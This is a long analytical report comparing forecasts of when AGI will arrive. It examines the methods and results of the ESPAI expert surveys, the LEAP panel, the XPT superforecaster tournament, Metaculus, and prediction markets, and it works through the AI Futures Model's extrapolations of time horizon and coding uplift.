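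The missing assumption about disruption could explain the whole gap only if respondents were extremely pessimistic. In 2023, people who gave probabilities put the chance of HLMI within 20 years at 35% on average, and the chance of FAOL at 12%. For disruption alone to explain that difference, they would have to see about a 65% chance of a disaster that prevents full automation in that time. The questions about specific tasks didn't include the assumption either, and respondents still gave most of those tasks at least a 50% chance within ten years.

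The best explanation is that the FAOL questions make people think of hard cases. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years but the automation of AI researchers in 109 years, although HLMI includes everything an AI researcher does. Nearly the whole gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations appears when people are asked about this one job. These respondents also expected all occupations to be automatable slightly before AI research, which is impossible, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

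The changes between the 2022 and 2023 surveys also support this explanation. For each survey, Grace and colleagues averaged the years that people named for a 50% chance, leaving out the most extreme answers. The FAOL date moved 38 years earlier, the date for the occupation that respondents had named as one of the last moved 32 years earlier, and the date for AI researchers moved 22 years earlier. The date for surgeons moved by six years, the date for retail salespeople by three, and the date for truck drivers hardly at all. So people seem to date FAOL by thinking of the hardest job they can. The survey had just asked them to do this, but had not asked the HLMI group.

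The word "occupation" may have an effect of its own. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that within 19 years AI could carry out a machine learning study and write a publishable paper. That is a large part of an AI researcher's job, but respondents in 2016 expected the job itself to take much longer to automate. The comparison is rough, because the answers are seven years apart and researchers also do other things, such as choosing which questions to study. AI Impacts could separate the effect of the word from the effect of the earlier questions by asking some people about FAOL without first asking about specific jobs.

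A third set of questions gives a date close to HLMI's. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. For example, if someone thinks their area has covered 20% of the distance in five years, the remaining 80% will take another 20 years at the same speed. The median result was 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL, according to Grace and colleagues. This is weak evidence that FAOL is the outlier. Each person considered only one area, and the date of HLMI depends on the slowest. On the other hand, 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and the calculation doesn't account for that acceleration.

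### A year or a probability

The team also randomly assigned each respondent one of two answer forms. Half estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived (the "fixed-probabilities" form). The other half estimated how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years (the "fixed-years" form). Each person had the same form throughout the survey to avoid confusion.

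Both forms of the question give three points on the same curve, and Grace and colleagues call them "logically equivalent". But in 2023, the people who named years gave HLMI a 50% chance within 17 years, or by 2040, while those who gave probabilities gave it the same chance within 34 years, or by 2057. Both groups were forecasting the same event, so this difference, unlike the gap between HLMI and FAOL, can't come from the definition.

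The effect of question form is larger than the 13-year change in the HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That change still reflects a change in opinion, because both surveys used both forms in equal shares. Even the form that gives later dates produced a nearer date in 2023 than the combined date from 2022, which was 37 years away.

The fixed-years form also gives later dates for the other milestones. The median respondent who got this form gave a 50% chance that retail salespeople's work would be automated by 2043. Only about 15% of the respondents who had to name a year for a 50% chance chose 2043 or later.

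It isn't clear why this happens. One possible reason is that the fixed-years form lets a sceptic dismiss the whole idea by entering 0% for every year. At least 15% of respondents did enter 0% for HLMI within ten years. With the fixed-probabilities form, the same sceptic has to name a year for a 10% chance, and may be reluctant to write down a date centuries away. The years printed in the question could also influence people's answers, but nobody seems to have tested either explanation on this survey.

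Research on forecasting doesn't show which form is more accurate, so Grace's team gives them equal weight. That is reasonable, but it makes 2047 a compromise between the 2040 and 2057 dates from two different groups.

### From three answers to one date

The team has to turn thousands of answers into a single curve. It can't simply average them, because some people gave years and others gave probabilities. The fixed years also differ, since the HLMI question asks about 10, 20 and 40 years and the FAOL question asks about 10, 20 and 50. The mismatch was originally a mistake, but the team kept it so that the surveys would stay comparable.

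Before the calculation, the team removes answers that make no sense, such as probabilities that fall over time, and replaces "never" with 100 million years. It then works as follows:

1. Each respondent's answers give three points, each with a number of years *t* and a probability *p*.
2. Software fits a gamma cumulative distribution function (CDF) to the three points. This is a smooth curve that starts at 0% on the day of the survey and rises towards 100%. Its formula is F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, where *k* sets the shape, θ stretches the curve over a longer or shorter time, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve end at 100%. The software chooses *k* and θ to make the sum of the squared errors, (p − F(t))², as small as possible.
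3. For each future year, the team takes the mean of all the respondents' curves.
4. The median date is the year in which this average curve reaches 50%.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl answer the fixed-probabilities form in 2023. Ana and Ben expect HLMI fairly soon, but Carl doesn't. A gamma curve with *k* = 2 fits each person's answers to within about one percentage point. The formula then simplifies to F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ)e^(−t/θ), where θ is about 7 years for Ana, 9 for Ben and 48 for Carl.

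| | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within | Chance by 2038, from the curve | Chance by 2043, from the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 years | 12 years | 28 years | 62% | 77% |
| Ben | 5 years | 15 years | 35 years | 50% | 65% |
| Carl | 25 years | 80 years | 185 years | 4% | 7% |
| Mean | | | | 39% | 50% |

The mean of the three people's curves reaches 50% in 2043, which is the group date ESPAI's method would give. Their individual median dates are 2035, 2038 and 2103, and the median of those is 2038, five years earlier. Averaging the three dates would give 2059.

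Extreme answers also affect these methods differently. If Carl's dates were ten times as far away, the middle date would still be 2038 and the average curve would reach 50% in about 2045, but the average of the three dates would jump to 2299. Nobody uses the mean of the years because a few extreme answers can distort it this much. In the real data, the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was 784,000 years, probably because about three people wrote "never".

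In the 2023 survey, unlike in the example, the mean of the curves gave an earlier date than the median answer. Among people who named years for HLMI, the mean of the curves reached 50% in 2040, while the median answer was 20 years, or 2043. Among those who gave probabilities, the mean gave 2057 and the median 2063. Most people give round numbers such as 20 or 50 years, so differences of a few years don't mean much.

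The AI Futures Project, by contrast, took the median of its forecasters' individual median dates, which gave 2030 for its own version of HLMI. ESPAI's date of 2047 is 17 years later, partly because the two surveys asked different people and defined HLMI differently. The difference in calculation may account for a few of those years.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

In 2024 Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts. He used more flexible curves, took the median of the curves instead of the mean, combined the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast, and showed how widely individuals disagreed.

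| 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His figure for FAOL under the original method, 2110, is six years earlier than the published 2116.

**The choice of curve** fitted to each person's answers makes almost no difference to the combined forecast. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a person's answers. When it fits badly, it tends to match two of the points and miss the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski found very poor fits like this for more than 15% of the data, so he used curves that pass exactly through every point. He also tried other standard curves and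 a different measure of error. The forecast hardly moved in any of these tests, and he writes that he doesn't fully understand why. The likely reason is that most of the original fits were acceptable.

**Taking the median instead of the mean** matters more, especially for early dates. A minority of respondents think HLMI is very close, which raises the mean probability but not the median. Among people who gave probabilities, the mean chance of HLMI within ten years was 18% and the median was 10%. Within 20 years, the mean was 35% and the median was 30%. For FAOL within 20 years, the mean was 12% and the median was 2%.

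Adamczewski rates this change's effect on the numbers as high, but his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low". He chose the median mainly for convenience, since it gives the same result whether one combines years or probabilities. However, the median can hide a large minority. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, he finds that one large group of respondents gives probabilities near 0% and another gives probabilities near 100%, so neither the median nor the mean describes a typical opinion.

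He also considered the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to very confident forecasts. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the lower forecast drops to 0.1%, the ordinary mean barely changes, to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. This method doesn't work on the survey data because many curves are practically at 0% or 100%, and a single 0% can pull the result to zero. When he limited every forecast to between 10% and 90%, the method worked and gave about the same result as the ordinary mean, so the ordinary mean in effect treats anyone who is more than 90% sure as overconfident.

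**Combining HLMI and FAOL** changes the headline date the most, from 2047 to around 2073. Adamczewski argues that the two questions are different wordings of the same one. Grace's team already combines the answers of people who named years with those of people who gave probabilities, so it would be consistent to combine tasks and occupations too. He also thinks separate results let readers choose the date they like. Of the first 20 articles Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

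Readers also mix up the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites the 69-year gap as an effect of wording, but it defines HLMI as machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, a much easier standard taken from an older survey. Under that definition, HLMI should come well before FAOL, so part of the gap would reflect a real difference between the two events.

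Adamczewski's combined date of 2073 gives the two questions equal weight, although more than twice as many people answered the one about HLMI. Weighting every answer equally would give an earlier date. More importantly, the FAOL answers may be late because the survey had just made people think about the hardest jobs, and it is debatable whether that made their forecasts more accurate. Thinking about hard cases is usually good forecasting practice, but AI researchers may exaggerate how hard their own job is to automate, and that job had one of the latest dates. The combined date therefore shows how much the wording matters, but it is a poor estimate of what researchers expect.

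**Showing the range of opinion** is the change Adamczewski is most confident about, although it moves no dates. In his combined forecast, the chance of full automation by 2048 is 20%, but a quarter of respondents put it below 1% and another quarter above 60%. He recommends quoting two dates instead of one, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

### How much of the distance to 2035–2040 comes from method

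A median forecast between 2035 and 2040 is 7 to 12 years earlier than the survey's 2047. Giving a median means naming a year for a 50% chance, which is also what respondents had to do on the fixed-probabilities form. The fairest comparison is therefore with the respondents who got that form, and their combined date was 2040. On this comparison, method alone accounts for seven years of the gap, which is all of it for a forecast of 2040 and a little over half for a forecast of 2035.

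Comparing the forecaster with the median respondent in that group, who said 2043, reduces the effect to 4 years. So 4 to 7 of the 7 to 12 years could come from how the question was asked and how the answers were combined. The other 0 to 8 years must come from something else, such as an easier definition of AGI, newer information or real disagreement.

Other choices widen the gap between the survey's date and 2035 to 2040. The gap is 17 to 22 years for the respondents who gave probabilities, 33 to 38 years for Adamczewski's combined date, and 76 to 81 years for the published FAOL date. Of the choices covered here, only the fixed-probabilities form moves the survey's date clearly towards 2035 to 2040.

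The chance of HLMI by 2040 varies just as much. It is 50% according to the respondents who named years and about 30% according to those who gave probabilities, assuming the chance rises steadily between their answers for 2033 and 2043. In Adamczewski's combined forecast it is below 20%. The two halves of the respondents differ only in which form of the question they happened to get. Yet a forecaster who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2040 agrees with one half and is clearly more optimistic about AI progress than the other.

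## Expert panels, superforecasters and open forecasting platforms

AI researchers know the technology, but few have a track record in forecasting. Other projects ask people who do, experts from several fields, or anyone who wants to answer. Their latest median dates for AGI range from 2030 to the late 2050s.

### Who sits on LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. In its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute explains that little earlier work had mapped the full range of views among experts and the public. ESPAI writes to every recent author at certain venues, whereas the institute looks for experts with high standing in their fields. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the members at launch:

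| Group | Members | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy specialists | 119 | Staff of organisations such as Brookings, RAND and Epoch AI |
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 are professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions |
| AI industry staff | 76 | 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economists | 68 | 54 are professors |
| Superforecasters | 60 | People with top records in geopolitical tournaments |
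| Public | 1,400 | Mostly keen participants in earlier studies, weighted to match the US population |

The first four groups, 339 people in all, are the "experts". Fewer than a quarter of them are computer scientists, so LEAP's median expert is usually not an AI researcher.

The panel's mix of experts may matter less than it seems. In the first three waves, the institute compared the expert groups with one another on 408 combinations of question and group, and found a statistically significant difference in 32, or 7.8%, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. This result also weakens the idea, based on a small set of interviews, that company researchers expect much faster progress than academics. But only 20 panel members work for the leading companies, and none of those three waves asked for a date for AGI.

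The institute describes the survey as monthly, and the panel completed ten waves between June 2025 and 7 July 2026. Each wave has its own theme, so the panel answers few questions twice. The fourth wave, in November and December 2025, was about AI's effect on AI research, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. People also drop out or skip waves. The 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both the first and eighth waves were about two thirds of the number at launch.

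### LEAP's dates for AGI

The panel forecast AGI in its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, assuming it happens, a 50% chance by 2047.

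Multiplying the two parts gives a rough overall forecast for the experts:

| AGI by | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

For the experts, the overall chance passes 50% in about 2057, halfway between 2050 and 2065 and seven years later than the headline date. For the superforecasters, it is 40% by 2047 and reaches 50% in about 2054 if their curve has the same shape as the experts'.

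These figures are approximate because the product of two medians can differ from the median of each person's product. Suppose three panelists give chances of 100%, 80% and 50% that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, chances of 50%, 80% and 20% that it arrives by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 50%, 64% and 10%, with a median of 50%. With other pairings, the true median can be lower than 40%. The multiplication is exact if the people who are surest of AGI also expect it soonest, because the same person is then the median on both questions. That is probably true of most of the panel, so 40% should be close.

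The 2039 date comes from the typical expert's own uncertainty, and does not mean that a quarter of the experts expect AGI by then.

The median expert gives a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Superforecasters put this milestone at 2028. Panelists therefore expect AGI about twenty years after AI can reliably do a day's programming work, which suggests they see large obstacles outside software or expect the last few occupations to take a long time to automate.

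LEAP has no earlier AGI date to compare with this one, but answers to a repeated question show the direction of opinion. In the summer of 2025 and again in wave 8, members rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Among individual members, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% went up by more than one level, and 11% went down by more than one level. If the institute had asked the superforecasters for an AGI date in 2025, they would probably have given a later one.

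The Forecasting Research Institute has published two later waves, and neither has a new AGI date. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth, on catastrophes and crime. Its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth, on benefits, which ran in June and July. Panelists were asked to suppose that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans across mental and physical tasks. The median expert still expected advanced economies to grow by only 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% recently. Panelists may expect businesses to adopt AI very slowly. But some may have pictured a weaker system than the one described, and if they did the same with the AGI question, their dates are too early for LEAP's definition.

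### Forecasting what the panel will say

Nobody can directly measure whether AGI exists, so LEAP asks members to forecast the panel's own verdict. This gives a vague question a definite answer and lets the institute reward accuracy. It also caused a dispute in November 2025 over a question from the first wave.

That question described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. In the "rapid" scenario, it writes prize-worthy novels and outdoes any software engineer. Members forecast what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as closest to reality. On average, the experts forecast that 23% would choose "rapid". In the launch post, the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

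Those are different quantities. Suppose Eve is sure that progress will be middling and that 23% of the panel will still call it rapid. Fay thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panelist will choose "rapid", and a 77% chance that none will. Both could answer 23%, though Eve thinks there is almost no chance that most panelists will choose "rapid". A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out the problem, and a blogger who writes as titotal published a full analysis. The institute corrected the paper and the launch post, which now give the 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose that scenario.

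A LEAP author defended the format, arguing that a panel's collective judgment is a reasonable stand-in for the truth. The critic also objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious, since it included household robots that load dishwashers, and that no option described less progress. The LEAP author replied that a panel member who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Two people who choose the same scenario may therefore expect quite different things.

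The AGI question avoids the worst of this. It asks how likely it is that more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. That is a yes-or-no event, so an answer of 80% is a real probability. But members still have to forecast the panel's opinion as well as AI progress. If 45% of members accepted that AGI existed in 2040 and 55% did in 2048, the date would be 2048, although the technology might have changed little in between. A lenient panel could also agree too early. LEAP's three years end in 2028, so unless the institute extends it, no panel will exist in 2050 to decide, and members have to imagine who would be on one.

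### Superforecasters in 2022 and 2023

In 2022 the same institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting catastrophes and the technologies that might cause them. They worked in teams and earned rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They made their final changes on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

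XPT also relied on human judgment to decide whether AGI exists, but on one person's. Its question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the book *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. An analysis by the institute and Rose Hadshar gives the median answers:

| Group | Number who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27 to 32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
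| All experts | 12 to 15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Experts on AI | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The bottom row is weak evidence of what AI experts thought in 2022, because the median of five experts' answers is just one person's answer. The gap between superforecasters and all experts is better supported. XPT's groups disagreed on most topics, and more about AI than any other.

A second XPT question used four tests instead of Bostrom's judgment. The tests were much like those in Metaculus's "general" AI question, but with the video game Montezuma's Revenge in place of the model car. The superforecasters' median date was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. On the same day in October, Metaculus's median for "general" AI was 2040, twenty years earlier than the superforecasters', even though the XPT tests did not require a robot.

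The teams' written arguments help explain the spread. One team thought its members differed mainly in how much weight they gave to recent models. Those with early dates extrapolated from the last year or two of progress, while those with late dates considered about 75 years of AI research, in which many optimistic predictions had failed. Others doubted that more computing power would be enough without a new idea.

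After the tournament, the institute asked participants about AGI again with a stricter definition, which required AI that can cheaply and fully substitute for human labour or that transforms the world just as much. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070. Drawing a straight line between the superforecasters' answers to the Bostrom question for 2050 and 2100 gives about 42% by 2070, roughly three times as much. The stricter definition may not explain the whole difference, because the follow-up offered no rewards and many of its 78 superforecasters had skipped the Bostrom question. Still, the superforecasters' 20.5% for the Bostrom question by 2050 was probably a forecast of something well short of strong AGI.

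Samotsvety (2023), a small forecasting group with a strong competitive record, expected AGI sooner than XPT's superforecasters did. In January 2023 it gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Its milestone was a system that could pass a hostile Turing test against a person in the top 5% who can consult experts. The 2030 figure was about thirty times the one XPT's superforecasters had given less than three months earlier. The release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts can't explain most of the gap, because Samotsvety's previous forecast, from 2022, was already 32% by late 2042, while XPT's figures imply about 13% by then. Samotsvety warned that members who find AI important might have been more likely to take part.

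By 2026 the gap between superforecasters and experts had closed, apparently because the superforecasters had moved a long way towards the experts. LEAP's superforecasters give an overall chance of 40% by 2047, about double what XPT's superforecasters gave for 2050, while the experts' chance by 2050 is much the same in both projects. The comparison is rough because the questions and many of the people differ. Todd, who sits on LEAP, judges that superforecasters still underestimated the last 18 months of AI progress more than the experts did.

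### Metaculus since 2020

According to The Decoder, Metaculus users earn points for accuracy, which encourages them to return and update their forecasts. For a question about a date, each user draws a probability curve. The site averages each user's latest curve, giving more weight to recent ones. Under its published formula, the weight of the *n*-th oldest forecast is proportional to e^√n.

Under this formula, the newest 60 or so of 1,900 forecasts carry half the total weight. The date therefore depends on fewer people than the "1.9k forecasters" label beside the AGI question suggests. This weighting keeps the forecast current, but a burst of news can shift the date by attracting a few dozen excited people.

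| Reading of the "general" AI question | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | | about 2070 | |
| October 2022 | | 2040 | |
| Undated, with 1,499 forecasters | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
| October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |
| February 2026 | 2029 | 2033 | |
| Mid-2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives the 2020 and February 2026 figures and reports that the median forecast moved about two years further into the future over the year to February 2026. The undated figure must be from before October 2025, because Metaculus already listed 1,800 forecasters by then, and it probably predates that shift too.

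The median date moved about forty years earlier between 2020 and early 2025, then later, to 2033, and then earlier again. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, saw the same pattern in a group of well-known forecasters. During 2025, nearly all of them shifted to later dates, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 shifted to earlier ones. The mid-2026 median, 8 November 2030, is only seven months later than the undated Metaculus median, 4 April 2030.

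The spread has changed more. Between October 2025 and mid-2026, the date for a 25% chance moved only seven months earlier, but the date for a 75% chance moved almost nine years earlier, so the range between them shrank from nearly 17 years to eight and a half. Metaculus users mostly came to see arrival in the 2040s as much less likely, while the chance they gave to 2028 did not rise much. Arrival between 2035 and 2040 was within the range of ordinary disagreement on the site in October 2025. For mid-2026, linear interpolation between the median and the 75% date gives a chance of a little over 70% that "general" AI will arrive by the end of 2035.

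Other Metaculus forecasts are hard to reconcile with this one. In mid-2026, Metaculus listed "weakly general" AI as arriving in September 2027 and the first superintelligent AI about 28 months later. That puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the site expected a system that can pass four tests and assemble a model car. Adding medians from different questions is inexact, only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, and a superintelligent program might still lack a suitable robot. But the more natural explanation is that many users treat each question separately, so a difference of a few years between two Metaculus dates probably means little.

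Users also do not seem to expect "general" AI to do all human work. The median forecast among 28 forecasters was that about 40% of the US population would be employed five years after AGI, a lower share than today.

### Points, money and questions that last for decades

Collective forecasts have a good record on ordinary questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million settled questions from four platforms. Events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, though the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. They were made hours to years ahead, so the study is better evidence for the reliability of a forecast of next year's inflation than of one about AGI in 2038.

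Forecasters also have less incentive to be accurate about distant events. Metaculus's AGI question is set to stay open until 24 December 2199. Someone who correctly expects AGI in 2065 will wait four decades for their points, much longer than someone who correctly expects it in 2029. A user who cares less about distant points therefore has a reason to lean towards early dates. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 and otherwise arrives in the 2060s, and cares half as much about points in the 2060s. They would maximise their expected reward by forecasting a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 67%, by 2035. Most people probably don't calculate like this, and many forecast because the subject interests them, but the incentive still favours early dates. Scores on the AGI question can't correct any resulting bias until AGI arrives.

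In prediction markets, traders bet money on their forecasts. A contract that pays $1 if an event happens should cost about 40 cents when traders think the chance is 40%. In January 2026, traders on Kalshi gave OpenAI a 40% chance of reaching AGI by 2030, and traders on Polymarket gave a 9% chance of AGI by 2027, according to the business site TechBullion. The Kalshi contract covers only one company, so the chance that anyone reaches AGI by 2030 should be at least as high. But a company can call a product AGI whenever it likes, so the outcome of a market about one company may depend on what that company announces.

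Long waits distort prices as well. If money earns 4% a year elsewhere, a trader who buys "yes" at 40 cents and holds it for four years needs the chance of AGI to be at least 47% to come out ahead. One who buys "no" at 60 cents needs it to be below 30%. Anyone whose estimate falls in between has no reason to trade, so the price can stay at 40% while informed traders think the chance is 32% or 45%. Some exchanges pay interest on money held in bets, which removes much of this problem.

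Manifold, where people bet with play money, has a separate market for each coming year on whether AGI will arrive before then. The criteria require a system that can in theory do any intellectual task a human can. *Forecasting AGI* compares these markets with Metaculus and judges the Manifold wording more subjective but closer to what people mean by AGI. The Manifold criteria don't require a robot or set a fixed test, so people will almost certainly disagree over whether a system qualifies.

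Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the best AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions and can answer questions too obscure or complicated for a prediction market. However, they have underestimated AI progress, as human experts have, so there is not yet reason to trust an AGI date from such a system more than one from a good panel.

### The chance of AGI by 2040

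The groups' forecasts for the same year are easier to compare than their medians. Values in the table that fall between published figures are linear interpolations, and each group's forecasts refer to its own milestone.

| Forecast | Milestone | Chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Bostrom affirms AGI | 11% |
| XPT experts, 2022 | Bostrom affirms AGI | 24% |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | Hostile Turing test against a top-5% person | 47% |
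| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Majority of the panel agrees AGI exists | 22% |
| Metaculus, mid-2026 | Four tests, including the model car | over 75% |

XPT's superforecasters gave 11% and Samotsvety gave 47%, though both groups had strong records, so forecasting skill doesn't explain these differences. Who chose to take part probably matters more. Only about a third of XPT's superforecasters answered the Bostrom question, Samotsvety's members volunteered, and Metaculus users pick their own questions.

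The large gap between LEAP and Metaculus in 2026 must come partly from their different milestones. A system could pass Metaculus's four tests years before it could beat a 90th-percentile professional in every office occupation, as LEAP requires, and LEAP's panel would then need time to agree that it had. The typical LEAP expert gives that milestone only a 22% chance by 2040, and strong AGI is harder still because it includes much physical work. Someone who gives strong AGI a 50% chance by some year between 2035 and 2040 is therefore far more optimistic about AI progress than that expert, unless LEAP's wait for a majority verdict adds a decade or more. They could still agree with Metaculus if they expect strong AGI to take another five to ten years after a machine passes the four tests.

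## Quantitative models and individual forecasts

A few forecasters publish a model that lets readers change an assumption and see how far the date moves, whereas panelists can give a date without showing how they reached it. The best known is the AI Futures Model. Its developers include the superforecaster Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence, all by the end of 2027.

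### The model's milestones

| Milestone | Definition | Compared with strong AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Covers programming only |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Covers AI research only |
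| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work | Leaves out physical work, but sets a higher standard for mental work |

An AI meets the AC definition if a company would give up its engineers before giving up the AI. The company could still keep its engineers because they are useful. SAR adds the judgment to choose research directions, design experiments and interpret the results. In the source, "AGI" means TED-AI, the only one of the three that comes close to strong AGI.

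### From a trend to a date

The version the group released at the end of 2025 starts from the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. The forecaster picks a horizon long enough to count as AC, works out how many doublings away it is, and multiplies that number by the time each doubling takes.

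For example, an Anthropic model had reached a three-hour horizon at 80% success by May 2026. That spring, Kokotajlo's median requirement for AC was a horizon of one year of work, or roughly 2,000 hours, which is 9.4 doublings longer. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run and 135 days in 2025. The horizon would reach one year of work in October 2031 at the slower rate and in autumn 2029 at the faster one. Requiring three years of work instead of one would add only seven months at the faster rate.

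By August 2026 the group had lost some faith in this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about whether the doublings will get faster, which can change the date a lot. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities that matter for AI research have also become harder to test.

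The authors now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the simple version of the model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months until AC = D × log₂((U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1))

Here U_now is today's uplift (Kokotajlo's median was 2), U_AC is the uplift that would count as AC (20), and D is the doubling time in months (5). With these values, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028.

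A third method uses revenue. The leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The forecaster guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first achieves AC, and extends the trend to that level. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he took as a reason for more confidence. This reason is fairly weak, because he guessed the inputs for all three himself, and the authors admit that they may have favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

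The full model also includes feedback. As AI gets better at coding and at choosing experiments, a company finds better algorithms sooner. Those algorithms produce a more capable AI from the same chips, which then does better research. Two things slow the loop down. Experiments need computing power however clever the researcher is, and an improvement has no effect until the company trains a new AI with it. An August update added this training delay to the model, which made very fast explosions less likely.

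### The input that moves the date most

The next table changes one input of the simple formula at a time, starting from August 2026.

| Input | AC arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians (uplift now 2, doubling every 5 months, AC at 20) | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.04 | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift now is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now is 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 2 months | Spring 2027 |
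| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 10 months | Early 2030 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

Today's uplift matters most because the evidence about it is so contradictory. A METR study found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4 on average. Using the highest of these figures instead of the lowest moves the forecast date by two and a half years.

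Anthropic's surveys show uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of two months. The corrected estimate is 3.5 months, because the company's newest model was unusually far ahead of its trend. Kokotajlo used five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. The level that counts as AC matters much less than the doubling time, since doubling the required level adds only one doubling time to the forecast.

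This formula gives a date between 2035 and 2040 only with extreme values. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, AC arrives at the start of 2035 if the doubling time is about two years, and at the end of 2040 if it is nearly three and a half years. None of the surveys or studies supports growth that slow. People who expect AGI in those years must therefore think that the trend will not hold, or that reaching AGI will still take a long time after AI has taken over programming.

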